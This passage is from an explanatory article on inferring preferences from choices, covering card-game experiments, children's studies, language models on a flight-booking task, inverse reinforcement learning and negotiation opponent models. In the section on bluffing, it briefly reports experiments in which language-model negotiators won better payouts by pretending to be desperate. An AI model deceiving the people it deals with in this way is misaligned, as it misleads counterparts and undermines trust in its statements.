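| Surprise only (1 / marginal likelihood) | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The card game shows why the likelihood alone does so badly. The humorous judge picks B with probability 0.78 from the full slate and 0.86 when A is missing. A modeller who looked only at those numbers would conclude that the second pick was better evidence of humour, when in fact the first was. Surprise alone also fails, because an unlikely choice can be uninformative. If all four bags contain X, any particular choice has only a one in four chance, but it reveals nothing about the chooser's preference for X.

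The exact choice model mattered less. Replacing logit with probit changed the correlations by at most 0.01. A model in which choice probabilities rise in proportion to utility did nearly as well for candy (0.96) but much worse for shocks (0.71).

For the feature-based approach, Jern and colleagues listed ten features, including the number of candies chosen and the number of bags rejected, and fitted a weight to each. When they fitted the weights on some cards and tested them on others, the average correlation was 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks. Penalising large weights raised the correlations to 0.85 and 0.88. The inverse model, which had no weights to fit, reached 0.98 and 0.90 on the same test cards, so the penalised version almost matched it for shocks.

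The students also disagreed a lot about shocks, which the averages don't show. Choosing four shocks over one suggests that the person finds all four bearable, but not that X is easier to bear than the other three. The two versions of the inverse model therefore rank that card very differently, and so did the students. Of the 39 students whose rankings the researchers kept, one group of 10 closely followed estimated utility, and another group of 13 followed the probability of X being the favourite. Neither version fitted a third group of six well, and the other 10 students belonged to no clear group. For 21 of the 39, a single feature fitted the rankings better than the inverse model did, although the feature varied from student to student.

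An earlier paper, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011), *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, reports the same numbers of students, exclusions and cards, so it almost certainly describes the same data. It measures fit by how many places each prediction was off. For candy, both versions of the inverse model missed by 2.3 places on average, compared with 7.0 for surprise and 17.8 for likelihood. The paper also tests a rival model that sorts the cards by one feature and uses others to break ties. For most students in the candy group, both feature-based models needed at least four features to match the inverse model. In 2011 the researchers rejected the feature-based approach as psychologically implausible on these grounds. In 2017 they wrote only that it had limitations, which fits the results for shocks better.

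### When two clues conflict

Darren Newtson tested two feature-based rules in 1974. According to the first, a choice is better evidence of a particular motive when the chosen option has fewer other attractions, and according to the second, when the person gives up more. He told participants about people choosing how to spend a Friday night: babysitting for a professor, going to the beach, or filling in for a friend at the library. He varied the number of reasons for each option and asked who was more eager to ingratiate themselves with the professor.

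The rules disagree in one of Newtson's comparisons. In a candy version of it, Lee takes a bag with X and A over two other bags of two candies each, while Rachel takes a bag with only X over two other bags of one. Lee gives up more, but Rachel's bag has no other candy that could explain her choice. Newtson's participants thought the evidence that X was preferred was stronger for the person in Rachel's position, and his theory couldn't explain why.

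Inverse decision-making can distinguish Rachel's choice from Lee's. Suppose each candy is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. By the logit formula, the probability that X is worth 2 rises to 0.658 for Rachel and 0.647 for Lee. Lee's liking for X has slightly less influence on his choice because a low-value A can make the bag less appealing even if he loves X.

Jern and colleagues repeated Newtson's six comparisons using candy, added two of their own, and showed each one to 20 people online, 160 in all. The average judgement went the way the model predicted in all eight comparisons, including the one between Lee and Rachel (p = 0.010). The experiment was too small to show whether people also got the relative sizes of the differences right.

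A third experiment, with 30 people, tested what they assume about mistakes in choosing. If Rachel always picks her favourite, we learn nothing new from seeing her make the same choice again. In all eight comparisons of this kind, people treated the extra choices or options as further evidence. They seem to assume that choices are partly random, as in the logit model. Whether real judges err randomly or systematically is a separate problem.

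These experiments test whether people reason like the model. They cannot show whether people infer preferences accurately, because the choosers were imaginary and had no real preferences.

### How children infer preferences

Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others, including beliefs, intentions, emotions and preferences, *theory of mind*. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022) review how it develops in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*. At around three or four, children start to understand that someone can hold a false belief, but this understanding isn't stable until five or six. They learn something about desires much earlier. The review distinguishes "preference theory of mind", the inference of what someone likes, from other kinds of theory of mind.

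Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, tested whether children notice what a chooser passed over. As Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) describe it in *The Child as Econometrician*, a squirrel puppet took five red discs from a box while a child of three or four watched. Red discs made up 100%, 50% or 18% of the box. The child was then asked to give Squirrel the toy he liked, choosing between a red disc, a blue flower and a toy that hadn't been in the box. Over two rounds with different toys, children picked the puppet's toy an average of 0.96, 1.29 and 1.67 times, respectively.

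The puppet, Squirrel, made the same picks every time, so the difference must come from what else was in the box. A puppet grabbing toys at random would take five red discs in a row about once in 32 attempts from a box where half the toys are red discs, and about once in 5,300 from one where 18% are. When every toy is a red disc, the picks give no information about what the puppet prefers.

Younger children can do something similar. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes an experiment in which toddlers of 18 to 24 months watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box where that kind made up either 18% or 82% of the toys. The adult played happily with them either way, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when that kind was scarce. In another study that Lucas and colleagues report, 16-month-olds saw an actor choose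 a boring toy six times. When exciting toys had outnumbered the boring ones, 44% of the toddlers' later offers to the actor were of a boring toy, compared with 9% when only boring toys had been available.

Children also pay attention to how consistent a chooser is. Jane Hu and colleagues showed 31 preschoolers a puppet that chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had picked B more often than A, but 86% of the children thought it would prefer A to B. A logit modeller would agree, since choosing B seven times out of ten suggests only a small difference in utility between B and C.

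Lucas and colleagues fitted a single Bayesian choice model to several of these studies. The model is a version of the mixed logit, which economists use to model the choices of car buyers and telephone customers. It reproduced the main patterns with very few adjustable parameters, and it also offers an explanation for one of the best-known findings about toddlers.

In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) had an experimenter taste two foods in front of a child, looking happy about one and disgusted by the other, and then ask for some. When she seemed to like raw broccoli and dislike crackers, the opposite of most children's taste, 69% of the 18-month-olds' offers were broccoli. Among 14-month-olds it was 12.5%, though that is one of only eight offers.

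Lucas and colleagues suggest that the younger children use a pooled model, in which everyone has the same preferences. This is a reasonable starting point because a model with separate preferences for each person can fit almost any pattern of choices, and so gives each pattern a low probability. Bayes' rule therefore favours the simpler model until there is enough evidence that people's preferences differ. In their simulations, a learner who watched a parent and a sibling make choices moved from the pooled model to the separate one as observations accumulated. When the two models started out equally likely, the simulated learner's offers of crackers rose and then fell, but the experiment showed no sign of this pattern. Starting with a 90% belief in shared preferences brought the simulation closer to the data, but they chose that figure in light of the data, so the better fit is weak support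 for the theory.

Other research puts the change much later. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* cites evidence that two-year-olds still let their own desires guide their predictions about others, and that children accept that desires are subjective only at around four. Adults may never entirely abandon the 14-month-olds' prior that other people share their preferences. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people's own views of political candidates influenced how they thought other voters felt about those candidates, even voters who had made a different choice. Similarly, an Apples to Apples player might assume that the judge shares their sense of humour.

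### Testing language models on repeated choices

Researchers disagree about what would count as theory of mind in a machine. In their introduction to the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a "ravine" between how scientists and engineers understand the term. It is easier to settle whether a system can predict someone's next choice, because the prediction can be compared with what the person chooses.

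*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a language model saw three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommended one and then learned which the simulated user preferred. The task had 624 possible users, each with fixed preferences. After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

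For comparison, Qiu and colleagues built a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. Its accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five, where guessing would score 33%. Eight language models from 2024 and 2025 did much worse. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. The best, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%. Asking the models to reason step by step, or giving them 30 rounds, made no meaningful difference. Newer models may do better, and Qiu and colleagues left open how models trained to reason at length would perform.

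People weren't very good at this task either. Those who played the assistant for 48 of the users improved from 39% to 47%. Participants in Jern and colleagues' candy experiment ranked evidence in almost exactly the order given by Bayes' rule, but they could see all the choices at once and had only one attribute to consider. The assistant's task is much harder because it involves keeping track of four numerical preferences over five rounds.

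Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on examples of the task, in two ways. In *oracle teaching*, the example assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In *Bayesian teaching*, the examples came from the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. These are the accuracies after five rounds:

| Model | Before training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
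|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant makes mistakes but is a better teacher than the oracle, which never does, probably because the oracle's answers depend on information the model doesn't have. In the first round, for example, nothing in the conversation explains why the oracle is right. The Bayesian Assistant's guess always follows from the choices so far, so a model can learn to derive the guess from those choices.

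The skill carried over to tasks the models hadn't trained on. With Bayesian teaching, Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels rose from 37% to 66%, and its accuracy at choosing real products from written descriptions rose from 54% to 73%. The shopping result matters more for a card player because products, like cards, don't come with a short list of scores, and no one had written a Bayesian model for the products.

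The researchers also collected choices from 500 real people. The untrained models did well with them after a single round but didn't improve after that. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option, which is frequently a good guess for real travellers. This assumption is another pooled model, and it fails when a user's preferences are unusual.

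All the systems were less accurate with real people than with simulated users, because people didn't always choose in line with the preferences they had stated. With real people, the models with Bayesian teaching beat the Bayesian Assistant. The Assistant checks whether each possible user is compatible with the choice and makes no allowance for mistakes, so one careless choice can rule out the right answer. The people in Jern and colleagues' third experiment made an assumption that left more room for mistakes.

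### Whether a trained model holds beliefs about the user

A language model could learn to imitate the Bayesian Assistant without forming any estimate of what the user likes. To check for this, Qiu and colleagues had the user ask the model questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and then calculated the best flight from the answers. This generally gave better recommendations than asking the model for a flight directly, and the answers were most accurate after Bayesian teaching. *Value of Information* (2026) also separates estimating preferences from using them. It prompts a model to estimate the probability of each possible preference, one feature at a time, from the user's past choices.

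Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma 2 9B. With Bayesian teaching, Gemma made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% with oracle teaching and about a third without training. Its errors were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the Assistant's last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-taught model.

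To look for beliefs, they used *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. In both trained models, probes could recover an estimate of the user's preferences from the middle layers, and the estimate was closer to the Assistant's after Bayesian teaching. Probes recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also inserted a particular belief about the user into the Bayesian-taught model. Its recommendations shifted partly in line with that belief. They then ran the explicit Bayesian calculation on the beliefs they had read from each model. The Bayesian-taught model was already about as accurate as its beliefs allowed, whereas the oracle-taught model's recommendations didn't reflect all the information in its beliefs. Giving the oracle-taught model the other model's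 beliefs improved its recommendations, but not to the other model's level, which showed that it had learned less about the user and also made poorer use of what it had learned.

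## Inferring preferences from action sequences and bargaining

In the examples so far, the judge picks a card or a flight, and the pick doesn't affect which options come next. Many of the choices people make do affect their later options. A chess player may give up a bishop only for what the loss makes possible three moves later. A modeller who treated each move as an isolated choice would wrongly conclude that strong players dislike bishops. To infer preferences from a sequence of actions, the modeller needs to model how the judge plans as well as what the judge likes.

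### Inverse reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns to act so as to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, a problem that Stuart Russell defined in 1998, goes the other way. The modeller watches an agent act and looks for a reward that would make its behaviour optimal or nearly so. The usual description of the agent's world has five parts:

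- a set of states, such as positions on a map
- a set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s), the reward for being in state s, which the modeller doesn't know
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less

The value of an action, if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, is

Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′),

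where the sum runs over the possible next states and the maximum over the actions available there. Planning enters through the second term. Giving up a bishop can have a high Q* in spite of the immediate loss, because Q* includes everything the move leads to.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, like the weighted sum of association and humour for cards. They had in mind tasks such as driving, where a driver trades off several aims but would struggle to write down the weights.

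### A detour through the park

Suppose the judge is someone who walks to work across this map:

| Street | Park | Street |
|---|---|---|
| **Home** | **Crossing** | **Office** |
| **Street** | **Car park** | **Street** |

The walker moves one square at a time, never diagonally, and can't enter a square twice. It has time for at most four steps. The direct route takes two steps. Six other routes take four steps, three through the park and three through the car park. Each step reduces the walker's reward by 1. The modeller thinks the walker is equally likely to be indifferent to the park or to get a reward of 4 for passing through it.

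Both kinds of walker always end up at the office, so a modeller who sees only the arrival learns nothing. The route is more informative. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of each action as

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q*(s, a′)).

This is the logit model with Q* in place of utility, and α measures how reliably the agent picks its best action. The modeller multiplies these probabilities along the route and applies Bayes' rule. With α = 1 and no discounting, suppose the walker goes from home to the crossing, up into the park, and round to the office:

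1. The first step, to the crossing, suits an indifferent walker, who takes it with probability 0.79. A park lover takes it with probability 0.50, because the street above leads to the park just as well. The probability that this is a park lover falls from 0.50 to 0.39.
2. At the crossing, the walker turns up into the park. A park lover does this with probability 0.87 and an indifferent walker with probability 0.11, so the probability of a park lover rises to 0.84.
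3. The rules leave only one way to finish the walk, so the last two steps add no evidence.

The first step was only slight evidence against a preference for the park, because the modeller knew that a park lover might set off in the same direction. As with the card judges, a modeller whose list of possible motives leaves out the real one, such as posting a letter, will wrongly attribute the detour to a love of parks.

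Ramachandran and Amir consider every possible assignment of rewards to states instead of only two. The modeller begins with a prior that suits the problem, such as a normal or Laplace distribution centred on zero if most states probably have little reward, or a distribution with peaks at both extremes if the agent is heading for a goal. For a simulated adventure game, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar states, since whether a door is unlocked makes no difference once the player has the treasure.

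The posterior is too complicated to work out directly, so their program samples from it. It starts with a random set of rewards and proposes small changes, always accepting a change that makes the rewards more probable and sometimes accepting one that makes them less probable. The average of the samples estimates the rewards. In simulated worlds with 10 to 1,000 states, this method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The paper also proves that a modeller who wants to act on the agent's behalf should plan as if this average were the true reward.

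When the agent's behaviour is optimal and the modeller knows all of it, Ng and Russell's algorithm finds the peak of the Bayesian posterior over rewards under a Laplace prior. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), most other non-Bayesian methods also amount to looking for such a peak, with different priors and different measures of how well a reward fits the behaviour.

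### Treating whole routes as options

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole routes instead of single steps. Their method has four stages:

1. Count the features of each observed route, such as its steps and its visits to the park, and average the counts.
2. Consider every probability distribution over routes that has the same averages.
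3. Choose the one with the greatest *entropy*, which means the one that spreads probability most evenly. Any other choice would favour some routes for reasons the observations don't support.
4. This distribution has the form P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z, where f is the route's feature counts, θ is the weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Find the weights by gradient steps.

The gradient is the observed average counts minus the expected counts under the model. It has the same form as the gradient for card picks because this is a logit model in which the slate is the set of all possible routes.

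Suppose the modeller watches the walker for ten mornings and sees the direct route four times, a park route five times and a car-park route once. The averages are 3.2 steps and 0.5 visits to the park. The weights that reproduce these averages are −1.24 per step and +1.61 for the park, so the park is worth about 1.3 steps to this walker, less than the two extra steps a detour takes. According to the model, the direct route is the walker's best, and the walker goes through the park half the time only because three routes pass through it.

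This conclusion depends on how the modeller counts the routes. If the walker thinks of the three park routes as one option and the three car-park routes as another, the modeller should list only three options. The same ten mornings then give −0.69 per step and +1.61 for the park, so the park is worth 2.3 steps and the detour is worth taking. As with "Romeo" and "Casanova", the problem is that the logit model counts near-duplicates as separate options.

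Listing every route is impossible on a real map, because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish from each state. It turns these sums into a probability for each action, then works forwards to calculate how often the agent is expected to visit each state. These visit frequencies give the expected feature counts.

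They tested it on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded over 100,000 miles of travel in 12 weeks. The map had more than 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described a route, including miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The researchers fitted one pooled model to 20% of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it the start and destination of each:

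| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Step-by-step choices, as in the Bayesian version | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Learning preferences at all produced most of the gain over the fastest route. The choice between the two learning methods mattered less. Ziebart and colleagues object to the step-by-step version because it can give equally good routes different probabilities. If one route leaves the start on its own road and two others share a road before they split, the first gets 50% and the others 25% each. That is a flaw if drivers see three separate routes, but about right if they see the last two as variants of one.

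The 2008 method is exact only when the outcome of every action is certain. When outcomes depend on chance, its formula multiplies a route's exponentiated reward by the probability of the chance events along it, which overestimates how often lucky routes occur. Ziebart and colleagues developed a version based on *causal entropy* for such cases in 2010, as *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) recounts. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that the published algorithms were still approximate and that exact ones learned rewards better. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the method as an alternative for cases where no single reward is clearly better than the rest.

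### Reading an opponent's offers

In bargaining, the choices the modeller observes are offers. Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating the price and delivery time of a laptop. If the buyer cares mainly about price and the seller would rather not rush the order, both gain from a cheap laptop that arrives late, but neither can see the other's utilities. An offer is both a choice among possible deals and a move in a sequence, and most negotiators start by asking for far more than they expect to get. The modeller therefore has to separate what the other side wants from how it bargains, with little evidence. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, note that people rarely exchange more than about ten offers.

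Both standard kinds of opponent model assume that a deal's utility is a weighted sum over its issues, here price and delivery, but they estimate the weights differently.

*Frequency models* assume that negotiators hold firm on what they care about. Each time an issue's value stays the same from one offer to the next, the issue's score goes up by 1 − t, where t is the share of the available time that has passed. Later repeats add less because a deadline pushes negotiators to concede even on important issues. Dividing each score by the total gives the issue weights. The models also count how often each value appears in the offers. The most frequent value of each issue gets a utility of 1, and the others get utilities in proportion to their counts.

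*Bayesian models* begin with a list of possible preferences. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, list every ranking of the issues by importance and turn each ranking into weights. With two issues, the more important one gets 2/3 and the other 1/3. They then assume a pattern of concession, in which the opponent starts with its favourite deal and gives up 0.05 of its utility per round. In round t, the offer should therefore be worth about u′ = 1 − 0.05t to the opponent. If a candidate set of preferences makes the offer worth u, its likelihood is proportional to

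exp(−(u − u′)² / 2σ²),

where σ is small if the modeller is confident about the pattern. Bayes' rule does the rest.

Suppose the buyer makes the four offers below. The modeller knows that buyers like low prices and fast delivery. For price, utility falls evenly from 1 at €800 to 0 at €900, and for delivery, from 1 for one day to 0 for six days. With σ = 0.1, the modeller's beliefs change like this:

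| Round | Offer | Expected utility | Utility if price matters more | Utility if delivery matters more | Probability that price matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €800, 1 day | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | €800, 2 days | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2 | €800, 3 days | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 3 | €820, 3 days | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The buyer starts by asking for the best of everything, so the first offer gives no information about the weights. In the last round the buyer concedes on price, but the probability that price matters more still rises, because the offer remains closer to the buyer's best price than to the best delivery time.

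If the deadline is round 10, the frequency model gives price a score of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 for staying the same in rounds 1 and 2, and delivery 0.7 for staying the same in round 3. The weights are then 0.71 and 0.29, which also puts price first. The counts of individual values do worse, because three-day delivery appears twice and one-day delivery once, implying that the buyer likes three-day delivery twice as much. Four offers are too few for such accidents to even out, as they might over hundreds.

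The Bayesian model avoids that mistake here because the modeller already knew what buyers like. Hindriks and Tykhonov's method can also learn this from the offers, by considering several shapes for each issue's utility: rising, falling, or peaking in between. With n issues and m shapes, there are n! × mⁿ combinations, so for larger negotiations the method learns each weight and shape separately, which is somewhat less accurate.

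### Whether a better model gets a better deal

Hindriks and Tykhonov tested their model in a simulated sale with four issues and 810,000 possible deals. Their agent works out which deals would give it the utility it is currently aiming for, and offers the one its opponent should like best. It lowers its aim only when it can't improve the offer for the other side. The buyer used the same strategy every time:

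| Dealer's method | Dealer's utility | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Trade-off strategy, which assumes equal weights | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| No opponent model | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Modelling the opponent didn't come at the opponent's expense. Compared with having no model, it left both sides much better off.

Competition results were less encouraging. In *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues point out that the top three agents in both the 2010 and 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competitions didn't model their opponents' preferences, yet beat agents that did. They suggest two reasons. A poor model can keep proposing deals the opponent dislikes, and in a timed negotiation an agent that is updating its model has less time to explore offers. They also say that the Bayesian assumption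 about concessions "fails in general", because no real opponent follows the assumed pattern exactly. Frequency models rely on weaker assumptions about the opponent's tactics and need much less computation.

That helps to explain why researchers kept using counting after neural networks arrived in this field. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) used deep learning for an agent's strategy but still estimated the opponent's preferences from the frequencies of its offers. *ChargingBoul* (2025), a competitive agent, also estimates preferences this way and uses the estimates to decide when to concede.

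### Language models at the table

Kuru and colleagues compared eight language models from 2024 and early 2025 with two frequency models. They ran 60 negotiations between simulated agents that concede roughly as people do, with at most 20 rounds each. After each offer, a language model received the history of one side's offers and had to state that side's weights and utilities. The researchers then used these estimates to rank all the possible deals and compared the result with the true ranking. These are the rank correlations for two of the five scenarios, with averages over all five calculated from the published figures. The last column is the average error in the estimated utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1:

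| Method | Car | Island | Average correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency model | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Frequency model with windows | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The second frequency model compares groups of offers rather than single offers, which makes it less sensitive to noise. Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models generally did better than the frequency models, but the simplest frequency model has a higher average correlation than any of the eight language models. That lead comes from Island, the scenario where the two sides' interests conflict most. On the other four scenarios, o4-mini was slightly ahead. Several language models were clearly better at estimating how much one deal was worth compared with another,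 which matters to an agent deciding how much to concede. All eight language models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) combine a language model with Hindriks and Tykhonov's approach in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*. Six agents, all running on GPT-4.1, negotiate over a sports facility with five issues. Only three of the 720 possible deals are acceptable to everyone. The agents talk as well as make offers, and the language model turns each remark into a simple statement, such as "prefers this option" or "this issue is important". Following Luce's choice axiom, the researchers assume that the chance that an agent stresses an issue is proportional to the issue's weight. The program multiplies this likelihood by the likelihood of the offer to update its estimate of the agent's preferences.

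They ran 500 negotiations with each method. The table shows the results when all six agents used it, together with the mean squared error in the lead agent's estimates of the others' scores:

| Method | All six agree | At least five agree, including both with a veto | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | 37% | 76% | – |
| Language model guesses the scores | 32% | 69% | 163 |
| Bayesian, offers only | 56% | 92% | 189 |
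| Bayesian, offers and talk | 62% | 89% | 159 |

Using the talk as well as the offers reduced the error and raised the rate of full agreement. But the language model's direct guesses were almost as accurate and led to fewer agreements than making no estimates at all, while the Bayesian model with the largest error did well. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method's errors were more balanced across the five opponents, but the difference is small. Their errors ranged from 99 to 217, and those of the direct guesses from 96 to 238. How the agents used the estimates probably mattered more than how accurate the estimates were on average. When only the lead agent modelled the others, adding the talk raised the rate of full agreement only from 45% to 46%.

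### Opponents who bluff

A negotiator has good reason to hide its preferences. Hindriks and Tykhonov note that a side that reveals the worst deal it would accept invites the other to insist on that deal. A negotiator can also give a false impression. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments by Bianchi and colleagues in which language-model negotiators got better payouts by pretending to be desperate.

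Suppose the laptop buyer cares more about delivery, but holds firm on price at first so that the seller will later offer faster delivery in return for a few more euros. The four offers are the same as before, so the Bayesian model still gives a probability of 0.94 to the wrong answer. The bluff is risky because the seller might accept three-day delivery straight away, but the model does not account for bluffing.

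Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest checking whether the probabilities settle on a few candidates. If they stay spread out, the opponent may be making offers more or less at random, and the agent can wait for a good one. This check doesn't detect a consistent bluffer, whose offers make the probabilities settle quickly on the wrong candidates. Konishi and colleagues assume that the agents' remarks are broadly truthful. They propose giving remarks less weight when they conflict with the offers, which would expose a careless liar but not one whose offers support the lie.

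A modeller could add bluffers to the list of candidates. If one buyer in five imitates a buyer with the opposite priorities, the four offers raise the probability that price matters more to the buyer only to 0.76. More offers of the same kind can never raise it above 0.80, because a perfect imitation looks the same as sincere offers. The judge in Apples to Apples has little reason to bluff like this, since one of the other players gets the point whichever card wins.

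## Inconsistent judges and ambiguous choices

A judge's preferences can be hard to infer even when the judge has no reason to bluff. Their picks may contradict each other, depend on which other cards are on the table, or fit opposite preferences equally well.

### Picks that form a cycle

Revealed preference theory offers a simple test of consistency. The modeller draws an arrow from each winning card to every card it beat. If no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, at least one card has no arrow pointing at it. The modeller ranks one such card first, removes it, and repeats the step for each lower place until no cards remain. This produces a strict ranking that fits every pick. If the arrows form a cycle, no strict ranking fits. A judge who picks A over B, B over C and C over A would need a ranking that puts A above itself.

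Economists apply the same idea to shopping and call it the strong axiom of revealed preference. Samuelson's 1938 theory lacked one of utility theory's implications for consumer demand, and he doubted that this was "really an important problem". Beck (2024) recounts that Hendrik Houthakker then showed that the strong axiom supplied the missing implication, and that Samuelson said he had always wanted a theory with all the same implications as utility theory.

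One cycle is weak evidence that a judge's preferences are inconsistent. The judge may like all three options equally, or noise may have produced the cycle. A Bradley-Terry judge with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 who compares each pair once will produce a cycle about 13% of the time, and one with equal utilities will do so 25% of the time. The model makes both directions of the cycle equally likely, so repeated cycles in the same direction would be evidence against it.

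When choices fail the test, the modeller can look for a less demanding model. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) uses constraint programming to find models that fit the choices exactly or approximately, including ones in which the person overlooks some options. Among the models that fit, it favours those closest to ordinary rational choice.

### Why card judges nearly always pass

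In Apples to Apples, the test for cycles can detect almost no inconsistency. The judge has a separate preference relation for each adjective, and each green card comes up only once per pass through the pack. A single pick produces arrows from the winner to the losers, which cannot form a cycle, so even a judge who chose at random in every round would pass.

If the adjective "Terrible" comes up again, the two picks can contradict each other only if the slates share at least two cards. When slates of four are drawn at random from Mattel's 375 nouns, about one pair of slates in 2,000 overlaps that much. Real slates overlap more, because players save suitable nouns for gloomy adjectives.

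The modeller can make the test stricter by assuming that only certain features matter. Suppose the judge picks a funny card that fits loosely over a plain one that fits closely for "Terrible", then makes the opposite choice between two new cards for "Awful". No noun or adjective has repeated, so there is no cycle. But if only humour, fit and the adjective's tone matter, the two picks conflict.

When a judge's choices seem to conflict, the modeller can attribute the conflict to an inconsistent judge or to a missing feature. For example, one winning card may have named a person, and the judge may like cards about people. Adding that feature removes the conflict, and a modeller who keeps adding features can remove nearly any conflict. The judge may therefore appear consistent because of how many features the modeller allowed.

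### Decoys

Some inconsistencies follow a pattern. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (2024), De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give a hypothetical example with two sightseeing trips that both include free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. A travel agent then adds a third trip, London without the coffee, which nobody has a reason to choose over London with coffee. The share choosing London with coffee nevertheless rises to 40%.

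Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*. The added option, called a *decoy*, is worse in every respect than one of the original options but not the other. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also describes the *compromise effect*, in which adding a different kind of option makes one of the originals more attractive by making it look like the middle choice.

The attraction effect is a bigger problem for the logit model than near-duplicate cards, because nested and mixed logit can't reproduce it either. In any random utility model, whenever London with coffee is someone's favourite of the three trips, it is also their favourite of the original two, so adding the third trip can never raise its share.

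A decoy can work without any change in the judge's tastes. Take card A, which scores 0.9 for association and 0.1 for humour, and card B, which scores 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose the judge averages each card's rank on the two features, giving association a weight of 0.55 and humour 0.45. The lowest average wins. Now add card D, which scores 0.2 and 0.7, so it is worse than B on both features but funnier than A:

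| Slate | A's average rank | B's average rank | D's average rank | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.45 | 1.55 | – | A |
| A, B, D | 1.90 | 1.55 | 2.55 | B |

Adding card D moves A from second place to third on humour and doesn't change B's ranks. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) similarly derives the attraction effect from changes in how the options rank on a fixed set of attributes. A logit modeller who saw only the second slate would conclude that this judge cares more about humour than association, when the judge in fact cares more about association.

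### Learning preferences through a noisy judge

Andrew Howes and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2016, in which the judge has stable preferences but doesn't perceive the options clearly. The judge has two sources of information:

- a noisy impression of each option's overall utility
- a noisy comparison of every pair of options on every feature, which comes out as higher, lower or about the same

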